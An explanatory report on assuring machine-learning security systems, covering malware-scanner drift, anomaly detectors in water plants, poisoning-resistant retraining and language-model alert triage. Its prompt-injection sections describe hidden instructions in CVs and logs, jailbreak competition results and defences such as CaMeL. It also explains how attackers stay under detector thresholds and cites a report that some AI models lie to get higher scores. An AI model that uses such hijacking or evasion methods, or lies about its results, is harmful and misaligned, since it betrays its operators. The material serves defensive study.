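Researchers developed Transcend, and in 2022 its successor Transcendent, to withhold predictions on files that no longer resemble the calibration data. The software compares each file with labelled calibration files of the predicted class and computes its credibility, the share of those files that fit the class at least as badly. If a malware scanner labels a file harmless, but only 8 of 1,000 harmless calibration files fit the class at least as badly, the credibility is about 0.8%. If the threshold for "harmless" is 2%, the software rejects the prediction and a person decides. Transcendent's developers used labelled data to set a threshold for each class, aiming for the highest F1 on accepted files while rejecting fewer than 15% of files.

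Herzog and colleagues followed sixteen combinations of detector and confidence score over 30 months, including four versions of Transcendent. With Transcendent, referring uncertain apps raised F1 on the remaining apps by 6.0 to 7.0 points, more than with any other combination, but the best version still reached an F1 of only 45.4. The researchers replaced Transcendent's own threshold search with one that needs no labels, so the original method might do better.

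Rejection did not stop the decline, and all sixteen combinations lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month despite monthly retraining. Transcendent's versions declined about as fast as the detectors they were built on, and their ability to rank errors deteriorated faster.

Distance scores can fail on drifting malware. CADE, another detector, treats an app as unfamiliar if it lies far from the centre of its class. Among the 1% of apps closest to a centre, CADE got 16.8% of its predictions wrong, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1%. Malware that imitates harmless apps would produce this pattern.

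Each month the researchers reset the threshold using scores from the previous six months, aiming for a workload of 400 referred apps, or 11.7% of arrivals on average. The share actually referred also drifted, ranging from 8.9% to 23.6% depending on the score.

When Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on older collections, F1 mostly stayed level or rose instead of declining. On one collection, with 50 new labels a month, a neural detector's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month. But the chance that it assigned lower confidence to a wrong answer than to a right one fell from 76% to 46%.

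### Estimating accuracy without new labels

While it waits for labels, an operator can estimate accuracy from the unlabelled inputs.

One method estimates a network's accuracy on new data by using labelled data to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of files above it equals the network's accuracy. Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled files, and its confidence is above 80% on 900 of the 1,000. The threshold is then 80%. If only 840 of 1,000 new files exceed it, the estimated accuracy on those files is 84%.

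A second method compares two networks trained separately. Wherever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 6% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 3%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on their errors, because both may make the same mistakes.

A third method, importance weighting, adjusts for a changed mix of inputs. Suppose a scanner catches 98% of malicious PDFs and 90% of malicious archives. If three quarters of the malicious files are PDFs, it catches 96% overall. If the mix changes to half and half, the estimate falls to 94%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such estimates assume the probability of each label for a given input stays the same even if the mix of inputs changes.

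The estimates can be good when that assumption holds. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that, on heart images with synthetic changes, average confidence misjudged performance by an average of 15.1 points, while the threshold method was off by 3.2. The threshold method's error rose to 18.8 points when it used energy instead of softmax confidence as its score.

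*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that researchers developed the threshold and disagreement methods mainly for changes in the mix of images and texts. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) identifies another weakness, that the evidence comes entirely from the network under test, and proposes adding a second, more general model.

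No such method can detect every failure. Suppose attackers write malware whose features exactly match those of ordinary invoices. The unlabelled inputs look the same as before, so no estimate changes even though the miss rate rises. The company can use the estimates as an early warning, but it still needs to collect labels when the estimates are good.

### Anomaly detection in industrial plants

Plant operators have few examples of attacks for training detectors. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) explains that normal operation, by contrast, is repetitive and easy to record. Detectors therefore usually learn a model of normal operation and raise an alarm when readings differ from it.

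Suppose water flows into a tank at three litres a second and out at one litre a second, and the tank's base is four square metres. The level should rise by 0.5 mm a second, or 30 mm a minute. If the level sensor shows no change, the sensor or a pump is faulty, or the reported flow is wrong. A neural network learns many such relationships from recorded data, without being given the equations.

The best-known public test bed is SWaT, a six-stage water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its operators ran it for seven days without attacks and four days with a total of 36 attacks, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025). One attack falsified a tank's level readings and switched off a pump to make the tank overflow.

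Seven days of normal operation include no change of season and little maintenance, so false alarms may be more frequent in a real plant. With only 36 attacks, even a detector that caught them all could have a true miss rate of up to 8%, and real attackers would not be limited to these attacks.

#### Scoring rules that inflate results

Many studies score detectors using point adjustment, which counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any moment during it. As a result, even a useless detector can get a high score.

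Consider a detector that ignores the plant and raises an alarm at random in 1% of all seconds. During a ten-minute attack, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 99.8\%$$

If attacks take up 10% of the time, the random detector gets an F1 score of about 0.96 with point adjustment and 0.02 without it.

*PhaseNet++* (2026) and *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) avoid point adjustment. But scoring every moment separately can be too strict, since one timely alarm may be all an operator needs. A more useful test would measure the share of attacks detected, the delay before the first alarm and the number of false alarms per day.

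The choice of threshold matters too. *Where Does Detection Fail?* reports how much a detector finds at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but uses the test labels to set the threshold that gives this rate. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand. *PhaseNet++* does this by using the 99th percentile of scores on normal data. With one score every ten seconds, that would still mean about 86 false alarms a day.

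#### Attacks within the normal range

An attacker who knows the tolerance can stay inside it. Suppose the detector predicts the tank's level one minute ahead and accepts errors of up to 5 mm. The attacker lowers the reading by a further 4 mm every minute. No single error triggers an alarm, but after an hour the tank holds 240 mm more water than the reading shows.

Adding up the errors makes this harder. A cumulative sum starts at zero and changes every minute according to

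$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - b)$$

where $r_t$ is the latest error and $b$ an allowance for ordinary noise. With $b$ at 2 mm, the attack adds 2 mm a minute and reaches an alarm limit of 20 mm after ten minutes, when the reading is 40 mm off. The attacker can still avoid detection by changing the reading by no more than 2 mm a minute, which adds up to 120 mm in an hour.

An attacker who controls several sensors can also falsify their readings consistently, so that all the learned relationships hold. The plant then needs a sensor that the attacker cannot reach, such as a separately wired float switch that stops the inflow. SINTRA's *Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026), from a project on protecting critical infrastructure, finds that many studies of anomaly detection now examine missing or faulty sensors, but far fewer examine coordinated attacks on several sensors at once.

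### A monitoring procedure for the file scanner

The company should log each file's hash, type, source and arrival time, the scanner's version and raw scores, a distance score, the outcome and any staff verdict. It should add later verdicts without overwriting earlier ones. Staff can use the raw scores to recalculate probabilities after the temperature or base rate changes.

Counting alarms is not enough to reveal that the scanner has started missing malicious files. On a normal day it holds 1,098 files, 99 of them malicious. If it suddenly caught only 50 malicious files, it would still hold 1,049, which is within ordinary variation. The number of confirmed malicious files would fall sharply, but that could also happen because fewer had arrived.

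The company can tell the two apart by testing the scanner each week on 300 malicious files that other organisations have just discovered. A scanner with the permitted miss rate of 1% should miss about three of them. It would miss eight or more in about 1% of weeks, while a scanner with a 5% miss rate would do so in about 98% of weeks.

Staff should also label a random sample of 300 delivered files every week. If the sample contains no malware, less than about 1% of delivered files are malicious, but that could still be nearly 7,000 a week. The sample is useful for detecting a complete failure and tracking changes in harmless traffic. A second sample of 300, from the 1% of delivered files with the highest probabilities of being malicious, gives a tighter limit where misses are most likely. If it contains no malware, that group has at most about 70 malicious files. Together the samples would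 add about 8% to the staff's weekly reviews.

| Measure | How often | Alarm limit | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files held | Daily | Outside the usual range for that weekday | Look for an email campaign or a software update |
| Files with an unusually large distance score (normally 100) | Daily | More than 150 | Inspect a random selection |
| Misses among 300 newly discovered malicious files | Weekly | 8 or more | Lower the alarm threshold and prepare to retrain |
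| Malicious files among 300 random delivered ones | Weekly | 1 or more | Search delivered files for similar ones |
| Malicious files found when other security tools recheck a week's deliveries after 30 days (normally 7) | Weekly | 15 or more | Find out which families got through |

The company should replace these starting limits with limits based on its own records, because files from the same campaign arrive together, which makes the counts vary more than they would by chance.

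An alarm should not trigger retraining automatically. An attacker could send strange files on purpose, wait for the company to add them to the training data and so plant a backdoor. Several rules make this harder:

1. New files wait 30 days before training, so that labels can settle. Analysts may make an exception for a new family that they have examined themselves.
2. The scanner's own verdict never serves as a label. Otherwise the malware it missed would return as "harmless" training data.
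3. Near-copies count as one file, and no outside source may supply more than 100 files a month. A single source would then need ten months to reach the 1,000 planted files that the specification allows for.
4. At least half of the new harmless files come from the random sample, because attackers can influence which files look unfamiliar.
5. The new version has to pass the specification's tests again, including those with altered files and planted markers. The test files include some from a protected collection that the monitoring process cannot change.
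6. The new version then runs beside the old one for a week without making decisions. Staff examine a sample of the files on which the two disagree, starting with those that only the old version would hold.
7. The company keeps the old version and its training data, so that it can go back if a poisoned file is discovered later.

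## Language models in security work

Staff still have to examine more than 1,000 held files a day, however well the company monitors its scanner. Security companies are trying to use language models for part of such work. These are networks that learn to predict the next token of a text. A model writes by repeating that prediction, and it can summarise threat reports, explain log entries or classify alerts by whether they deserve attention. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that its output starts a database search or sends an email and the result becomes part of its next input.

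### Accuracy in sorting alerts

Language models do well at sorting alerts when somebody has already selected the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic. On a set of 100 alerts, GPT-5 sorted 98% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 96%. On a smaller set of 35 alerts, Sonnet sorted 89% correctly.

Finding the evidence is harder. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. Each agent received one alert at a time and had to search the logs itself. Of 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack, and five common types of agent missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of those 225. The agents often dismissed an alert because a search returned nothing, though they may simply have run the wrong search. Letting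 an agent review its own decisions increased errors. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it to an analyst. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

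The test was narrow, however, so the miss rates mostly show how agents handle one kind of alert. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing all others would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than the new system, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and on another network harmless errors might also trigger the same rules.

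In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike used real alerts from Windows computers, labelled by analysts at a large security centre. General-purpose models without special training were right 55% to 67% of the time. The strongest of them, Claude Opus 4.6, recognised only 47% of the malicious cases, though newer models may do better. A much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, reached 82.6% after training on 388,336 alerts.

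Simple rules also did well in the same study. The untrained 30-billion-parameter model reached 87.5% accuracy on the validation alerts when an early version of the instructions told it to apply fixed numeric limits. The fully trained model reached 87.7% on a sample of those alerts. The researchers rejected the fixed limits as brittle and unhelpful to analysts, but the result suggests that much of this task does not need a language model's reasoning.

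### Why radii and proofs do not carry over

A picture stays recognisable when every pixel changes slightly, but for text, no simple measure of distance, such as the number of changed words, separates harmless edits from harmful ones. Adding "not" to "the administrator has approved this login" reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

Open-ended outputs also make language models harder to verify. A verifier can check whether a classifier still gives the correct class the highest score, but a summary has no correct class, and two good summaries may not share a single sentence.

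Language models are too large for most proofs anyway. Verification is already difficult for transformers with 70,000 weights, and the model Khanna and colleagues trained has more than 400,000 times as many.

Statistical tests still work if the company restricts the model to fixed answers such as "dismiss" and "pass on", because it can then count errors on labelled cases and calculate upper bounds on the error rate as before. The company still needs adaptive testing, and it has to consider that someone may have planted poisoned documents in the model's training text.

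### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process. For example, a job applicant could use invisible text in a CV to instruct a recruiter's model to approve it. Security work is especially exposed because attackers write much of the material the model processes, such as the file names, email texts and web requests that end up in logs.

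The name recalls SQL injection, an old flaw in websites that use databases. A carelessly written program pastes the text a visitor enters into a database command, and the database executes part of that text. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this remedy does not work for language models. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. It has no internal boundary between instructions and data that a programmer could enforce. Developers can mark the data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases does not help much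 either, because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction.

He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its permissions. Designers should assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use. He writes that the task may not suit a language model if an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has also said that the problem may never be fully solved.

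### Measured resistance

In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and AI developers, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that participants succeeded against every model.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark builds on that competition, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a 2.0% chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the chance was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

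Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results for up to 15 attacks, which were 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download Nemotron and Kimi. An electricity company may prefer such a model because confidential files then stay on its own computers, but the model would need much stronger protection around it.

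When researchers tested published defences with attackers who adapted to them, the defences did much worse than first reported. Anthropic therefore also tested Opus 5 with adaptive attackers. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | The same with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
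| Writing software | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a desktop | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the software tests, about one in 180 attempts succeeded, and attackers broke a third of the scenarios. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, attackers would have broken about two thirds, so some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

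Attackers broke none of the 129 browser scenarios, but even if those scenarios were independent and typical of real use, the 95% upper bound on the share that attackers can break would still be 2.3%. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact system they want to attack. However, the attacker in the software tests had trained against earlier models, which probably made Opus 5 look somewhat stronger than it is.

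Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks and another on 4,282. On 40 difficult tasks, new attacks hijacked the copy trained on more attacks up to 19 times and the other up to 11 times. The researchers blame a lack of variety in the larger collection, much as McFadden and colleagues did for malware detectors.

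Filters that discard suspicious documents have a different drawback, as they can prevent an agent from completing its work. In one test on the same model, an agent behind such a filter completed only 16% of its users' tasks while under attack. Security teams often need the agent to examine the documents that such a filter would discard.

### Limiting what an attacker can gain

Limiting what a hijacked model can do is the more dependable protection. David C recommends safeguards that do not use a language model, and passes on the rule that a model should have no more permissions than the person whose text it is processing. The company would not let an unknown sender release a held file, so a model that reads the sender's emails should not be able to release one either.

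CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe its main parts:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan. It does not process untrusted material.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted material and returns only values in a fixed format, such as a date or an amount.
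3. The software labels each value with its origin and with what the agent may do with it.
4. Before every use of a tool, the software checks these labels against written rules.

Suppose an analyst asks the agent to extract the amount from a held invoice and email it to the accounts department. The privileged model takes the recipient from the analyst's request, and the invoice supplies only the amount, so hidden text in the invoice cannot change the recipient. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return a wrong amount.

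According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public test of everyday office work. They attribute many of the failures to rules that treat all outside data as equally risky. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions that Microsoft's FIDES also controls the flow of information.

Tallam and Miller, who propose their own additions to CaMeL, list several gaps:

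- CaMeL trusts the user's request. If an attacker persuades an employee to paste in a harmful text, that text reaches the privileged model.
- A summary can repeat misleading text from a document, and a person may act on it.
- Information can leak indirectly. If the number of web requests depends on a secret number, anyone who can see the access log can work out the secret.
- Somebody has to write and maintain rules for every tool, and running two models takes more time and money.

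Such designs also cannot protect a model's verdict from manipulation. If a model has to decide whether a file is harmless, its answer must depend on the file's content, so instructions hidden in the file can influence it too. The company can only ensure that a manipulated verdict of "harmless" does not release the file without further checks.

### Getting the same answer twice

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random using these probabilities. The temperature controls how random this choice is by dividing the model's token scores, as in temperature scaling. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and a 99.995% chance at 0.1. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

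The same prompt should then always produce the same output, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying answers. According to tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026), this happens because services process several users' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. As in the earlier example of adding 1 to 100 million, the order affects the rounding. When two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then builds on that choice. In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, which first diverged around the 103rd token.

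A language model's output can change with the number of requests processed together, unless the software uses the same order of calculation for any number. A fixed order can be slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each case. A company that runs its own model can make this change and keep the model version and hardware fixed. A customer of an online service depends on the provider to do so, and should store the full prompt and output so that auditors can at least see what led to a decision.

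Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and rewording the prompt may still change them. Repeatability also lets an attacker with a copy of the model check in advance whether an attack will work.

### Confidence and agreement

A model is harder to calibrate when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Khanna and colleagues found that the probability of the final label was almost always close to 100%, whether right or wrong, because the reasoning had already stated the conclusion. They also asked an untrained model to judge the answers. Its confidence stayed near 73% in almost every case, so no alert qualified for automatic dismissal.

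Training a second model to recognise wrong answers worked better. The researchers set its threshold so that 98% of the dismissed alerts in the validation data were harmless. On alerts from the following week, the figure fell to 90.8%, so about 9% were malicious instead of the intended 2%. For a model trained to answer without reasoning, the figure was 98.3%, but that model dismissed only 22% of the harmless alerts, compared with 65% for the system with the second model.

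Another common method is to ask the model several times and see whether the answers agree. As with an ensemble, disagreement is a reason to refer a case to staff, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. At one stage of training, the model was right about 82% of the time, yet it gave the wrong answer in all eight attempts on 5.4% of a sample of alerts. If the errors had been independent, this would have happened in only

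$$0.18^8 \approx 0.000001$$

or about one case in a million. A model tends to repeat its mistakes because every attempt uses the same weights and the same input. One of the five types of agent that Tsegai and colleagues tested took a majority vote over several investigations, and it too missed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

### When a small classifier is the better choice

For the company's scanner, a small classifier is a better choice than a language model. The scanner chooses between a few fixed outcomes, and the company has plenty of labelled files. Verifiers can handle small networks, so the company may be able to prove its requirement on added content. An attacker can still evade a small classifier, but cannot give it instructions in plain language. A language model that was right on 82.6% of files would make 17,400 errors a day. It would probably do better, since most files are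 easier to judge than alerts, but it would have to be right on 99% of the harmless files to match the scanner.

A language model could be more useful for the 1,098 files that the scanner holds each day. It could collect information about each file's sender, look for similar files and explain what a suspicious script seems to do. It would need only read access, and staff would check its findings against the original file.

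Letting an agent release held files would do more harm than good under the company's weighting of errors, which treats one missed malicious file as equal to 500 false alarms. If the agent had the same error rates as the best system by Tsegai and colleagues, it would spare staff about 987 reviews of harmless files a day but release about three of the 99 malicious ones. Those three would be equivalent to about 1,500 false alarms, more than the 987 avoided. The agent would have to miss fewer than 2% of the malicious files to break even, and the scanner's misses alone already use up the 1% that the specification allows.

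## Accepting a system for use and supervising it

By now the electricity company has test results, attack reports and monitoring plans from several teams. A manager who did none of this work has to decide whether to install the scanner. An assurance case sets out the argument for that decision so that someone else can check it.

### An assurance case for the scanner

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a computer model of air traffic over the UK, divides such a document into parts. A goal claim states what the system achieves, and the context states who will use it and where. Smaller claims support the goal, and each needs evidence and a justification. The company should also record what could still make each claim false. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out that adversaries and conditions unlike those in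 field tests can undermine an argument based only on testing.

This is the scanner's case, with invented results:

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The scanner holds a file when its corrected probability exceeds 1/501 | Logged probabilities and decisions agree on 30,000 files | One file in 1,000 is malicious | Probabilities near the threshold may be wrong |
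| Traffic | About 100 of 100,000 daily files are malicious | Monthly review found 81 to 119 a day | The review finds most malware | Malware that nobody has found |
| False alarms | At most 1% of harmless files | 74 alarms on 10,000 files; upper bound 0.9% | Future traffic is similar | New suppliers and software |
| Misses | At most 1% of malicious files | 3 misses on 1,000 files; upper bound 0.8% | Other tools found a fair sample | New malware families |
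| Attack without a copy | At least 90% of files still held | 24 of 1,000 got through | Attackers see only "held" or "delivered" | Someone may leak the scores |
| Attack with a copy | At least 90% still held after changes of up to 50 bytes | 71 of 1,000 got through | The testers' attacks were close to the best | A better attack, or larger changes |
| Training data | 1,000 planted files create no working backdoor | A planted marker got 240 of 300 malicious files through | None | The claim is false |
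| Added content | Harmless padding never lowers the probability | No counterexample among 20,000 padded files | The search covered the likely kinds of padding | There is no proof |
| Retesting | Every new version passes the same tests | Installation software rejects untested versions | Nobody can bypass it | Staff under time pressure |

The company should replace the failed claim with a weaker one that the evidence supports, rather than remove it. Suppose that with only 100 planted files, the marker gets 3 of 300 malicious files past the scanner, which is within the permitted miss rate. The company can then claim resistance to 100 planted files and limit each outside source to 100 files in the whole training set, rather than 100 a month. An attacker who controls several sources could still plant more than 100 files. The manager can accept this remaining risk, reject the scanner or ask for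 more protection.

The case applies to one version of the scanner. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US defence department, therefore requires a plan for maintaining assurance over the system's lifetime. After each monthly retraining, the company has to replace the old results with new ones.

### Claims of one failure in 10,000

Suppose a supplier claims that its scanner misses fewer than one malicious file in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, the scanner must catch about 30,000 independent malicious files without a miss to support this claim. At 100 malicious files a day, the company would need 300 days to collect them, and by then the oldest would no longer resemble current malware. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 47,400 files.

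Attack results cannot support such a claim either, because the attempts are not independent. Suppose testers make 30 attempts on each of 1,000 files. If attempts on the same file tend to fail together, most of the 30 add little information. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts per file and $\rho$ the correlation between their results. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 30,000 attempts are worth about 1,935 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.16%.

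Even this bound covers only attacks like those in the test. A real attacker learns from failed attempts and reuses whatever works. The scanner's failure rate might be close to zero until someone finds a working trick, then close to 100% on files that use it.

### Staffing the review

At the permitted error rates, the scanner holds 1,098 files a day. An analyst can review 100 files in an eight-hour shift, at 4.8 minutes each, so the company needs 11 analysts on duty each day.

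Eleven analysts can review 1,100 files a day, which leaves almost no reserve. If the daily number of held files varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be about 33, and the team would fall behind on nearly half of all days. The monitoring samples add 86 files a day, and the new total of 1,184 requires 12 analysts. Since each analyst works five days a week, the company has to employ 17 to have 12 working every day, before allowing for holidays and illness.

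Suppose analysts wrongly release 3% of the malicious files they review. That is about three files a day, compared with one that the scanner misses. The share that the whole system stops is

$$0.99 \times 0.97 \approx 96\%$$

The specification limits only the scanner's misses, so the system could meet it and still let 4% of malicious files through. The company should add a limit for the whole process. It can measure the analysts' error rate by mixing ten known malicious files into their queue every day, on isolated machines. If analysts release none of these files in 30 days, the upper bound on their error rate is 1%.

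### Automation bias

People who work with a computer aid may follow it instead of checking for themselves. This is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested it in a simulated flight task. Participants with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid did worse at monitoring than participants without one. They missed events the aid did not point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

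Simulated flight differs greatly from reviewing files, but a later experiment on face matching found a related effect. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked several hundred volunteers to rate the similarity of two faces. Some first saw a label giving an earlier decision on whether the faces matched. The labels shifted the ratings towards that decision, whether the volunteers believed it came from a person or a computer. Volunteers distinguished matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with or without the labels, so the labels changed how much similarity they required for a match.

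The company can reduce this effect by hiding the scanner's score until the analyst has recorded a first opinion. It should test the change with the planted files, because analysts without the score may need more than 4.8 minutes per file.

Over-reliance can also leave staff unable to take over when the software fails. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with Germany's BSI and other partners. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as pumps and turbines. The agencies warn that operators can lose their manual skills, and recommend training them to check the software against other evidence, such as separate temperature sensors or voltage readings.

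### Face matching and morphed passports

The network at a border gate turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software compares the list for the traveller with the list for the passport photograph. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose two photographs of the same person typically score 0.7, photographs of different people score 0, and the gate opens above 0.4. If the gate wrongly accepts one impostor in 10,000, and five travellers a day use another person's passport, an impostor gets through about once every five and a half years.

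A morphed photograph makes this calculation irrelevant. The attacker blends photographs of two people, and one of them applies for a passport with the result. If the list for the blend points midway between the lists for the two original photographs, a live picture of either person scores

$$\frac{0.7 + 0}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.49$$

and the gate opens for both. A threshold of 0.5 would stop them, but it would also reject more genuine travellers whose passport photographs are old or poor.

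Passport staff may not notice a morphed photograph. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. These were ordinary photographs, and a good morph should be harder to spot because it resembles both people whose faces it combines.

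Software can look for signs that a photograph blends different faces. NIST's *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations* (2025) distinguishes two methods. Single-image detectors examine only the submitted photograph. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught up to 100% of morphs made with software covered in their training, but sometimes well under 40% of morphs made with unfamiliar software. Differential detectors also use a second, genuine photograph of the person, and they caught a more consistent share of morphs, between 72% and 90%.

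Both methods are limited by how rare morphs are. If one of 10,000 photographs submitted each day is a morph, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms and at most one correct detection. A passport office can avoid most of this work by taking the photograph itself, so that the applicant has no file to alter. Differential detection is better suited to the gate, where a camera takes a second picture anyway, and it remains useful for passports issued before the office began taking the photographs.

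To support a claim that the false-match rate is below one in 10,000, testers again need 30,000 independent trials, which here are comparisons between strangers. A group of 250 volunteers forms 31,125 pairs, but these are not independent because each volunteer appears in 249 of them, and one person whose face resembles many others can cause many false matches. Strict independence requires using each person only once, so 250 volunteers provide only 125 pairs, and 30,000 pairs would take 60,000 people.

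### Fallback and rollback

The company also has to decide what to do with files when the scanner crashes or malfunctions. Holding every file would stop nearly all business, and 11 analysts would need about 91 days to review one day's files. Delivering every file would let in 100 malicious files a day.

Suppose the company keeps its old antivirus product as a fallback, and it catches 70 of those 100 files. At 500 units per miss, the other 30 cost the company 15,000 units a day, ten times the scanner's normal cost. This is acceptable for a few hours but expensive for a month. The company could reduce the loss by also holding all programs and archives while it relies on the fallback.

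CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that any AI-enabled process in a plant have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators set the performance and safety thresholds that trigger the return. The company could switch to the old product if the scanner misses eight or more of the 300 newly discovered files two weeks in a row, or if its scores on a fixed set of files change unexpectedly. It should practise the switch and check whether an outsider can cause it, because an attacker who can crash the scanner with a malformed file can then attack the weaker product.

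Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the scanner. It helps if the latest update caused the fault, but the older version is worse at detecting recent malware, and attacks that once worked on it will work again. If someone discovers poisoned training files, every version trained on them is suspect, so the company may have to go back several months.

### Checking the installed model

Developers often compress a network before installing it, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 values about 0.0078 apart, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.0039. For a single weighted sum of 1,536 inputs that are each 1 or −1, the rounding errors mostly cancel and typically shift the result by about 0.09. But an attacker who chooses the signs of the inputs can make all the errors add up to as much as

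$$1536 \times 0.0039 \approx 6$$

A compressed scanner can give the same results as the original on ordinary files and still be easier to attack. The company therefore has to repeat the attack tests and any proofs for the compressed version.

Equal accuracy does not show that two networks are the same. Doran trained a digit classifier on two similar platforms and got similar recognition rates but different errors. The training software had chosen and ordered the examples at random.

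A matching hash shows that the company has installed the right file, but the network's decisions also depend on the processor and the software that runs it. The company should run the tested and installed versions side by side on 30,000 of its own files, which need no labels and arrive in about seven hours. If all the decisions agree and the files are independent, the two versions disagree on fewer than one file in 10,000, or ten a day. Near-copies among the files weaken this estimate. Since only about 30 of the files would be malicious, the company should also compare the versions on its 1,000 malicious test files.

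Hardware can also make mistakes during operation. In a lockstep design, two processors run the same program and a circuit compares them at every step. Doran expects systems with expensive graphics processors to compare only the final results, though he describes the research on this as inconclusive.

A controller also has to respond on time. Doran timed a simple addition of two lists on a graphics processor 300 times, and the duration varied. A protection device that has to disconnect a power line within 20 milliseconds needs a guaranteed maximum response time. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on test equipment and later connecting the software to real hardware outside production, which would reveal many such delays.

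### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a perturbation limit.

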